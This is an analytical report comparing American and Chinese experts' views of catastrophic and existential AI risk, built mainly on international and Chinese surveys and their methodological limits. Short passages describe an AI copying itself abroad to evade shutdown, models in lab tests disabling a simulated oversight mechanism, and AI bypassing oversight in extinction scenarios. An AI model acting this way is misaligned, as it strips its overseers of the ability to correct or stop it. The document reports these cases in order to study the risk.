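# American and Chinese Experts' Views of Catastrophic AI Risk

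## Who the experts are and what counts as catastrophic AI risk

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). In both countries, some prominent scientists have warned that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or slip out of human control, while other specialists find such warnings far-fetched. Diplomats now need to know whether the two expert communities see the danger differently, and why, so that they can tell whether both sides are discussing the same danger. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) discusses a dialogue on AI risk between the two governments that followed a summit of Presidents Trump and Xi.

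Comparing American and Chinese experts' views is difficult because the terms for catastrophic AI risk and the phrase "Chinese expert" each have several meanings.

### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world, including mass death, whether or not humanity survives. For example, it would be a catastrophe if terrorists used AI to help design a virus that killed fifty million people. Existential risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out or permanently and severely loses power over its own future. Such a loss of power would occur if AI systems ran every army, power grid and government, and people could never regain control. Most conceivable catastrophes would not be existential, so a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the chance of an existential one at 0.1% without contradiction.

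Speakers do not always distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries, including the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei explained existential risk as "a threat to humanity as a whole", which could describe a disaster with or without survivors. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, distinguished the two more carefully, warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks".

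The two routes to catastrophe that experts discuss most often are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use AI for attacks, fraud or weapons. For example, a criminal gang might have an AI system write software that shuts down a city's hospitals. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, a company might order the shutdown of an AI system that manages its servers after the system has already copied itself to rented machines abroad, where it keeps running. This could happen without anyone intending it. The two routes can also combine, since a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control.

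Sources differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with an advisory panel that includes a Chinese nominee, reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own authority weakens. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a lower bar. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". If engineers could not switch off one model for an afternoon, the European definition would arguably cover the episode, but that of Bengio and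 colleagues would not. A loss of control under either definition need not be a catastrophe, since a stray program on three rented servers may do no harm.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent, a program that acts by itself, to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent went past the coin to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to get the coin, as the researchers intended. This failure was harmless, but the worry about extinction starts from the same kind of mismatch in a far more capable system. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, describes an AI system that bypasses human oversight because it is an obstacle and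 alters the Earth's environment on a large scale. The system is not hostile to people but is indifferent to their survival.

That scenario usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. An example would be a single system that could replace an accountant, a chemist and a court interpreter, and learn another profession as readily as they could. Definitions of AGI and related terms differ in how capable a system must be, so forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the definition used.

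### Which experts

Technical researchers build and study AI systems, and the large international surveys draw their respondents from this group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), for example, surveyed the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Laboratory leaders, such as Amodei and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, decide what their staff work on and see results before the public does, but they also have an institution to promote. Policy scholars study strategy, law and diplomacy. Government advisers help officials write rules and standards, and some of them also work as technical researchers or policy scholars.

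A study can mix different kinds of experts with little comment. Wasil and Durgin prioritized senior faculty, experts at leading AI companies, policymakers, and officials likely to advise them. Their American material therefore includes a congressman and several senators, whose authority is political, while much of their Chinese material comes from professors and a standards committee. Some of the differences between the American and Chinese quotations may reflect the speakers' professions. MacCarthy and Schonander think these professions complement each other. They want each government to send senior officials together with genuine technical experts, and they point to a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

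One person may also hold several of these roles. Ya-Qin Zhang directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, served as a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues, and signed the 2024 IDAIS statement, so he can appear in three bodies of evidence that look independent. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, is a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, notes that the company job gives him some incentive to stress safety. It adds that Chinese experts tend not to voice beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom to speak where the leadership has not settled its view.

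### Which experts are Chinese

Researchers assign people to countries by nationality, place of study or place of work, and these methods classify many of the same people differently. Grace and colleagues used respondents' undergraduate university as a proxy for country of origin, and acknowledged that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey in the same series, also grouped people by undergraduate education. MacroPolo (2019), a research group that studied the Chinese economy, drew a random sample of 69 from the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at a leading AI conference, then used undergraduate institution as its first proxy for where each of them came from.

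Whether a survey classifies researchers by education or by workplace matters because many of them move between countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, studied a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 edition of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those with first degrees from China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Classifying this group by education would label as "Chinese" the opinions of people who mostly worked in the United States. Classifying by workplace would label as "American" the opinions of many people educated in China, since 27% of the researchers at American institutions had studied in China as undergraduates, compared with 31% in the United States. Most of these researchers also stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at American institutions in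 2019 and found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% of the 2019 sample to 28% of a comparable one in 2022. By the 2025 conference, half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, according to figures from *The Economist* in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. More of China's graduates now stay in the country, so "educated in China" describes a different population in a recent survey than it did in 2016, even if the questions are the same.

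Some individual experts are also hard to classify by country. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then founded the AI company Moonshot in China in 2023. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Wasil and Durgin list Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, under the United States because he testified before the Senate.

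It is hard to say which way this biases a comparison. If Chinese-educated researchers in California adopt their colleagues' opinions, sorting researchers by where they were educated will make the two countries look more alike than they are. But emigrants may have differed from their classmates before they left, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

### Three explanations of a difference

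If American and Chinese experts appear to disagree, they may be using words differently. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Verbal disputes* gives the example of two teachers who disagree about who is the best student. One means the student with the highest average grade and the other means the student with the most A grades, so both can be right. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Verbal Disputes* that getting past such a misunderstanding is progress either way, because it leaves either agreement or a clearer disagreement. If American and Chinese experts are using words differently, the gap between them should shrink when both answer about the same event, with the harm, cause and deadline specified.

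The wording of a question can produce large gaps between forecasts. Grace and colleagues put two logically similar questions to different respondents. The forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years for machines doing every task, but within 122 years for the automation of every occupation. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates a related point with a die that has a star on one face and might have one on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if you are asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if you are asked whether one *could*. Two experts with identical beliefs may likewise give very different numbers if one hears "could AI cause a catastrophe?" and the other hears "will it?"

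Experts who use the same risk categories can still define them differently. Tsinghua CISS, a policy institute in Beijing, recommends the risk categories of Bengio and colleagues as a framework for talks between China and the United States, but it limits malicious use to misuse "by nonstate actors". Bengio and colleagues set no such limit, so only their category would include an attack by a government.

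The second explanation is empirical: the experts believe different things about how AI will develop. In that case their stated probabilities or dates should differ even for a well-defined event, and should move when both sides see the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts over loss of control to three matters of this kind, namely what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A severe loss of control needs all three to go wrong, so one can write its probability as a product:

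P(loss of control) = P(capable) × P(harmful tendency, if capable) × P(enabling deployment, if both)

An expert who puts capability at 50%, harmful tendency at 20% and deployment at 50% multiplies them to get a risk of 5%. Another who agrees about capability and deployment but puts harmful tendency at 2% gets 0.5%. Their estimates differ tenfold only because they disagree about harmful tendency, so they know to look for evidence about that factor.

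Experts who see the same evidence may still interpret it differently. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues report, AI models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. Someone who thinks the instruction caused this behaviour will barely change their view, while someone who sees a general tendency will change it a lot. So if experts converge after seeing the same evidence, that strongly supports the empirical explanation, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence against it.

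The third explanation is that the experts have different priorities. If so, experts who consider a catastrophe about equally likely should still differ in where they rank reducing the risk, because they weigh it against other goals, such as economic growth, medical care or national strength. Probability estimates alone cannot show this, so testing the explanation requires asking experts what they would give up to reduce the risk.

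All three explanations can be true at once. Suppose two engineers, Adams in Seattle and Chen in Hangzhou, estimate how likely "loss of control of AI" is by 2050. Adams says 20% and Chen says 2%. But Adams was counting any day on which a developer cannot shut down its own model, while Chen was counting only a permanent loss of control over many systems. Because their definitions differ, both then estimate how likely it is that AI systems nobody can stop will cause a million deaths by 2050. They then study the same new set of shutdown tests and answer again.

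| Question | Adams | Chen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loss of control", undefined | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| The defined event | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| The defined event, after the shared tests | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

Fourteen of the eighteen points between Adams and Chen came from using words differently, and three more disappeared once they had the same evidence. Suppose they now have a fund that can pay for one project. Research on control would cut the probability of the event by a tenth, which would save 5,000 lives on average by Adams's estimate (a tenth of 5% of a million) and 4,000 by Chen's. Both agree that diagnostic software for rural clinics would save 3,000. Adams chooses the research, but Chen chooses the clinics despite expecting them to save fewer lives, because Chen thinks that patients who are ill today have the stronger claim. They now disagree about priorities, which further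 tests of AI systems would not resolve.

These distinctions are seldom so clear in published statements. *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a 2023 Chinese commentary in the translation series of the Washington think tank CSIS, finds "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism" in talk of extinction by superintelligent AI, but says China and the United States should respond to international concern about "technological loss of control". The passage doesn't show whether the writer thinks extinction is improbable, regards loss of control as a different and milder event, or simply ranks other problems higher.

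### Four kinds of evidence

In a survey, many people answer the same question and their answers can be expressed as numbers, so surveys are the best check on the empirical explanation, provided that respondents understood the question in the same way. Signed statements, such as those of IDAIS, show which sentences people from both countries are willing to sign, but they do not show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is, and signatories may interpret the same sentence differently. Scientists give their reasons in their own articles, speeches and interviews, but collections of these can be selective. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are. Official and policy documents record what institutions have committed to, which can differ from what the experts who advised them believe. *Promising Topics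 for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 such documents from governments and companies in the two countries.

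## International surveys that include researchers trained or working in China

In the large international surveys of AI researchers, respondents from China and the United States answer the same questions, which makes the surveys a natural source for comparing the two countries. But the organisers wanted to measure opinion across the whole field, so any national comparison has to rely on subgroups, which are often small or cover a whole continent.

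### Forecasts from 2016

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of these surveys. For the first, in May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The researchers asked when the world would have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, respondents who took their first degree in Asia forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America.

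The paper also gives separate figures of 28 years for respondents with first degrees from China and 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States, but these are based on only 36 and 53 people, respectively.

A gap in years can exaggerate how much two groups disagree. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, and averaged curves tend to rise slowly. If two groups' curves both rise by half a percentage point a year near 50%, a group that is ten points less confident will reach 50% twenty years later. Still, the 2016 gap is too large to attribute to chance. After controlling for gender, seniority, citations and question format, Grace and colleagues found that North American forecasts were almost three times as long as Asian ones.

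The gap also varied by job. The Asian and North American forecasts were nearly identical for truck driving, at 10.2 and 10.6 years, but they were 31 and 41 years for surgery and 104 and 169 years for the automation of every occupation. Retail sales was an exception to this pattern of wider gaps for more distant forecasts. Both groups expected its automation fairly soon, but the North American forecast of 20 years was twice the Asian one.

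Grace and colleagues published their result on harm only for the whole sample. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2016 survey is evidence that Chinese-educated researchers expected powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show whether they feared it more.

### Extinction and other outcomes in the 2023 survey

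AI Impacts ran its survey again in October 2023, and this time it published opinions about extinction by region. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues the year before, a response rate of 15%. Respondents with first degrees from Asia still expected HLMI earlier, by 11 years compared with those from all other regions combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, so the two figures do not show that the gap shrank.

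Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of existential risk used here. The median estimate was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that extinction is a Western concern.

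Another question points in a different direction. The team told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These were the median answers:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
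| First degree elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Works in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Has thought more about the issue | 15% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Has thought less about the issue | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group. The Asian-educated respondents looked more worried than the North Americans on the extinction question but more hopeful here, with higher medians for both good outcomes and a lower one for "on balance bad".

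Part of the explanation may be that only the second question assumes that HLMI arrives. On the extinction question, respondents have to allow for the chance that it never does. Suppose that an Asian and a North American respondent both think HLMI would carry a 5% risk of extinction, but the first thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever arriving and the second thinks 60%. Their estimates of the overall extinction risk from HLMI are then 4.5% and 3%. Greater confidence that HLMI is coming can therefore make the Asian answer higher than the North American one, but it can't raise that answer to 10% unless weaker AI adds substantial risk.

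The two questions also describe different events. Someone who thinks machines might govern people kindly could count that as disempowerment without calling it extremely bad. People may also give an outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

I suspect a five-point difference between medians of this kind doesn't need a deep explanation. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so a few answers can move the median a lot. If 51 people in a group of 100 say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles to 10% if two people switch from 5% to 10%. The paper gives no margin of error for the regional medians and does not state which version of the extinction question they come from.

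The version matters. The team gave each respondent one of three wordings at random, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

| What causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

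Extinction caused by an inability to control advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so its probability should be no higher than that of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Perhaps mentioning control led respondents to imagine a particular scenario. The change in wording moved the median by five points, as much as the region of a respondent's first degree did.

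Both differences are small compared with the spread of individual opinion, and two typical researchers from the same region could easily disagree by more than the regional medians do. For the first wording, the middle half of all responses spanned 19 percentage points. A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the means far above the medians.

### How much people have thought about the risk

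Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. This four-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between regions. The median was 5% for respondents in both industry and academia.

This may not mean that study leads to concern, because worried people also have more reason to study. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges this problem. The paper also reports a doubtful figure, that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This cannot be right if the same group's median was 5%, as listed in the table above. It also fits badly with the result for the whole sample, in which only 38% gave such an outcome a chance of 10% or more.

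Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, similarly found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

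If researchers in one country have encountered arguments about catastrophic AI risk more often than those in another, that could partly explain a national difference in concern. AI Impacts asked its respondents where they had studied and how much they had thought about the issue, and it has posted anonymised data. An analyst could in principle check whether the regional gap in concern persists among people who have given the issue equal thought.

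AI Impacts has more recent results, from a 2024 survey, but appears not to have released them as of early December 2026. Its *FAQ* described them as "coming soon". In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that they "should be out soon".

Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys' questions and samples differ, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

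### The dispute over the wording

Headlines reduced the 2023 results to the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. In particular, some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

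In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to asking researchers for forecasts, which they think treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that a probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain or divided the field is, and that the question does not let respondents describe the risks of AI in other terms.

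Grace replies that misunderstandings have made the surveys look less robust than they are. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she accepts some of the blame because the team's account of its 2022 survey was terse. In the published paper, the team points out that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that it paid respondents $50 so that people without strong views would also take part. It also reports that only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners did not dominate the sample.

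Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes assumes HLMI, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are just as high or higher. I find the complaint about forecasts harder to answer, because the survey's own results varied widely with how the team asked the question. When the team asked in which year HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it instead named some years and asked for probabilities, the answer was 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 11-year difference between Asia and everywhere else. In an extreme case that the paper cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers put the question.

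But slanted wording distorts a comparison between countries less than it distorts the headline figure. If a question raises everyone's estimate by half, the more worried group will still be more worried. The comparison is misleading only if people from different countries react to the wording differently, which could happen if one group takes "disempowerment" to mean rule by machines and another takes it to mean unemployment.

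### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that did not ask for forecasts. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020. Recipients started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the final dataset contains 4,260 responses.

They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers into categories. The most common was malicious use, called "misuse" in this report, at 10.6%. Incorrect or inappropriate use came next at 9.9%, followed by misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

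O'Donovan and colleagues regard that last figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It is useful evidence about priorities, but it doesn't contradict the 5% medians from AI Impacts, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The result also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put "alignment and control" in a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" in another with 1.0%. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, and less if the coders gave some answers more than one label.

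Much of the difference in worry was associated with respondents' expectations about future AI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the questionnaire did not define the term. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

The paper gives no separate results for the United States or China, although its sample includes hundreds of researchers from each. Of the 3,765 respondents who said which country they work in, 25% (about 940) work in the United States and 8% (about 300) in China. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents by gender, type of employer and some of their attitudes. The only national check they mention is for the United Kingdom, whose researchers did not differ markedly from the rest.

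Even a country breakdown would reveal only a fairly large difference on existential risk. If the true share is 3.4% in both countries, the gap between two samples of this size should, 95% of the time, be smaller than

1.96 × √(0.034 × 0.966 × (1/300 + 1/940)) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. At 3.4%, about ten of the 300 people in China would name existential risk, and about 32 of the 940 in the United States. If only six in China did so, their share would be 2%, and no one could tell whether the missing four reflected a national difference or luck. The real margin is a little wider, since some respondents left the question blank.

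The UCL data would better test the more common worries. For malicious use, the margin of error is about four points, which is large but less than half of that category's 10.6% share. If Chinese researchers worried half as often as Americans, the difference would therefore be easier to distinguish from sampling error for malicious use than for existential risk, where it probably could not be distinguished.

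### The 2026 forecasting panel

The most recent benchmark comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel new questions every few months. The panel's experts include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and members of the public also answer. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

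The institute specified its catastrophe more precisely than AI Impacts did. AI must directly kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the probability under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median estimates were:

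| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures and the AI Impacts medians measure different things. The institute would count a pandemic that killed a billion people, even if humanity recovered fully, but not a permanent takeover by machines that killed no one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an earlier forecasting exercise, from 2022, in which the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were much lower, at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

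Experts, superforecasters and the public all consider smaller disasters far more likely. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

The same experts gave risk estimates that differed fivefold between the scenarios for 2050 and 2100, which assumed different speeds of AI development. Experts in two countries could therefore report different risks because they expect AI to develop at different speeds, even if they agree about everything else. When comparing countries, it helps to ask experts about both the risk and the speed they expect.

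Forecasting Research publishes one median for all its experts, with no separate figure for those in China. Some of its questions also have a Western slant. When it asked whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, it counted only action by the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

### What "Asia" and English-language questionnaires can show about China

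The AI Impacts result for Asia is the closest figure in these surveys to a Chinese estimate of existential risk, but it is only a rough proxy. In 2016, 36 of the 68 Asian-educated respondents who gave HLMI forecasts had studied in China, and another 20 had studied in India. The 2023 paper does not include this breakdown. A region's median may also differ from that of its largest country. For example, if five Chinese-educated researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 10%, and five from elsewhere in Asia answered 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the median for all ten would be 10%. The Chinese median would be 5%, the same as North America's in the actual survey.

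The two surveys also group researchers differently, AI Impacts by where they earned their first degree and UCL by where they work. If both surveys published results for China and those results disagreed, this difference would be one plausible reason.

Language also narrows the samples. UCL offered its questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English. AI Impacts likewise recruited researchers who had published at international venues. These researchers have probably read the Western arguments about AI risk, whether or not the arguments convinced them. Researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, engineers who don't publish at all, and advisers who write rules for the Chinese government are unlikely to appear in either survey.

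Low participation among invited researchers seems a smaller problem. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely as the average recipient to respond to the AI Impacts survey. But this figure doesn't show whether those who didn't respond held different opinions from those who did.

Using a single English questionnaire avoids differences between the two countries' results caused by translation. Respondents may still understand the English words differently, especially if they normally discuss AI in Chinese. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many internationally active researchers educated in Asia take existential risk seriously. Finding out what the wider Chinese AI community thinks requires surveys in Chinese, which some Chinese institutes have conducted.

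## Surveys carried out within China

Three surveys between 2021 and 2024 asked people in China about extreme risks from AI. None used a random sample of AI researchers, and only the first reported separate results for a group of eminent researchers.

### The 2021 survey on strong AI

The oldest of these surveys also comes closest to senior expert opinion. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang, reports responses collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. Sun is a researcher at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng directs. They shared a 13-question online form through the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends, and received 1,032 valid responses.

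Only 29% of the respondents, about 300 people, worked in AI, split almost evenly between scholars and developers. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other professions. The respondents were probably more interested in the distant future of AI than their colleagues, since they chose to answer a survey about it that was passed on by the contacts of an AI ethics group.

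The questions concerned strong AI, which Zeng and Sun defined as human-level general AI and superintelligence taken together. One respondent could therefore have in mind a machine that merely equals a person, and another a machine far beyond anyone. These were the main results for the whole sample and for respondents with academic honours:

| View | All respondents | With academic honours |
|---|---|---|
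| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | about 69% | 75.81% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |

The first two majorities must overlap. At least about 45.5% of respondents (68.41 + 77.13 − 100) said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it, and at least about 37% said both that it poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans. These minimums are approximate because respondents could skip questions. Many of those who gave both answers presumably meant that a disaster could happen, not that they expected one.

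The Chinese answers show that support for developing AI is poor evidence that someone dismisses the risk. Some people outside China also see grave danger in AI and want to build it anyway. Amodei, for example, runs a company that builds the technology he warned the Senate about.

### The scholars with academic honours

The right-hand column of the table covers fellows and distinguished scholars of three Chinese scientific associations, for AI, computing and automation, and of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Zeng and Sun count 63 of them. Their existential-risk figure of 72.13% fits 44 people out of 61, which suggests that two skipped the question. If the 61 were a random sample of such scholars, the margin of error would be

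1.96 × √(0.7213 × 0.2787 / 61) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. The true share could then be anywhere from 61% to 83%. The honoured scholars' figure is less than four points above the one for all respondents, and if three of the 44 had answered "no", it would have been below it. So the survey can't show whether eminent scholars were more worried than everyone else, only that a clear majority of those who answered saw an existential risk. The real uncertainty is larger than 11 points, because scholars who accepted the invitation may differ from those who did not.

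Some of these respondents gave as reasons the lack of any trustworthy guarantee, people's inability to constrain the behaviour of strong AI, and its competition with humans for resources. Western researchers who worry about extinction use much the same arguments. In the full sample, too, the most common answer to an open question about the risks of strong AI was that it might be uncontrollable, ahead of unemployment and inequality. In the University College London survey, by contrast, few researchers named existential risk or control as their main worry, but that survey asked about AI in general. Asking specifically about machines at least as capable as humans directs respondents' attention to control.

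The same scholars expected little progress by 2030. Zeng and Sun asked what level "autonomous" AI, meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, could reach by then. The percentages are consistent with 62 respondents, of whom 13 said the level of a fruit fly, ten said a rat and only three said a human. Another 17 thought autonomous AI would not arrive by 2030. Most of them were therefore describing a danger they placed well in the future, though events since 2021 may have changed their estimates.

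### People inside and outside AI

Respondents who worked in AI were less likely than those in other fields to say that strong AI poses an existential risk. Humanities and social science scholars were the least enthusiastic about developing it, although 63.64% were in favor. That group was small, and the percentage is consistent with 35 of 55 people.

Perhaps AI specialists knew better how limited the systems of 2021 were. Their careers also depended on the field's reputation. The first explanation would be more convincing if they had been much more likely to think strong AI impossible, but about 12% of them apparently said it would never arrive, compared with 11% of all respondents.

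In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about the issue gave higher probabilities of extinction. This looks like the reverse, but both results could hold in either country, because a specialist in image recognition may work in AI for twenty years without thinking much about its long-term effects.

### When respondents expected strong AI

Respondents most often chose 2050 as the date for strong AI, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% of respondents, and 87.88% of those in AI, chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. Since "after 2120" has no upper limit, these percentages appear to include everyone who named a date.

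Zeng and Sun compare the figure with a 2018 survey by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, in which they say 90% of AI scholars put the date at around 2109. They infer that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than scholars elsewhere. The figures don't support this, because many of the 89% may have expected it decades before 2109. Corvino and Li (2024) also misread the figure in *Survey*, a report on Chinese students' opinions. They took it to mean that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120, which is impossible if more people chose 2050 than any other date.

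If anything, the most popular date, which was 29 years away in 2021, fits the earlier international evidence. China-educated researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 28 years. The match could easily be a coincidence, since one figure is the most popular answer in a survey and the other comes from a combined probability curve. Some respondents also seem not to have held firm views, since about 76% of those in AI said that strong AI was achievable, yet nearly 88% picked a date for it.

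### Why a "yes" is not a probability

The Chinese 68% and the 5% median that North American-educated researchers gave AI Impacts don't show that Chinese respondents were far more worried, because the 68% is a share of people and the 5% is the probability that a typical person assigned to an event. Someone who thinks that strong AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it poses an existential risk.

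A yes/no answer depends on a person's probability and also on how high a probability has to be before that person calls it a risk. Imagine ten researchers whose estimates are 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their median is 5%. The share who say "yes" depends on the threshold they use:

| Lowest probability that counts as "a risk" | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
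| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% |

With the lowest threshold, this imaginary group matches the North American median and almost exactly matches the Chinese share of "yes" answers, so the Chinese and North American respondents could have had identical beliefs. But if the Chinese respondents said "yes" only to risks above 25%, they were much more worried than the North Americans.

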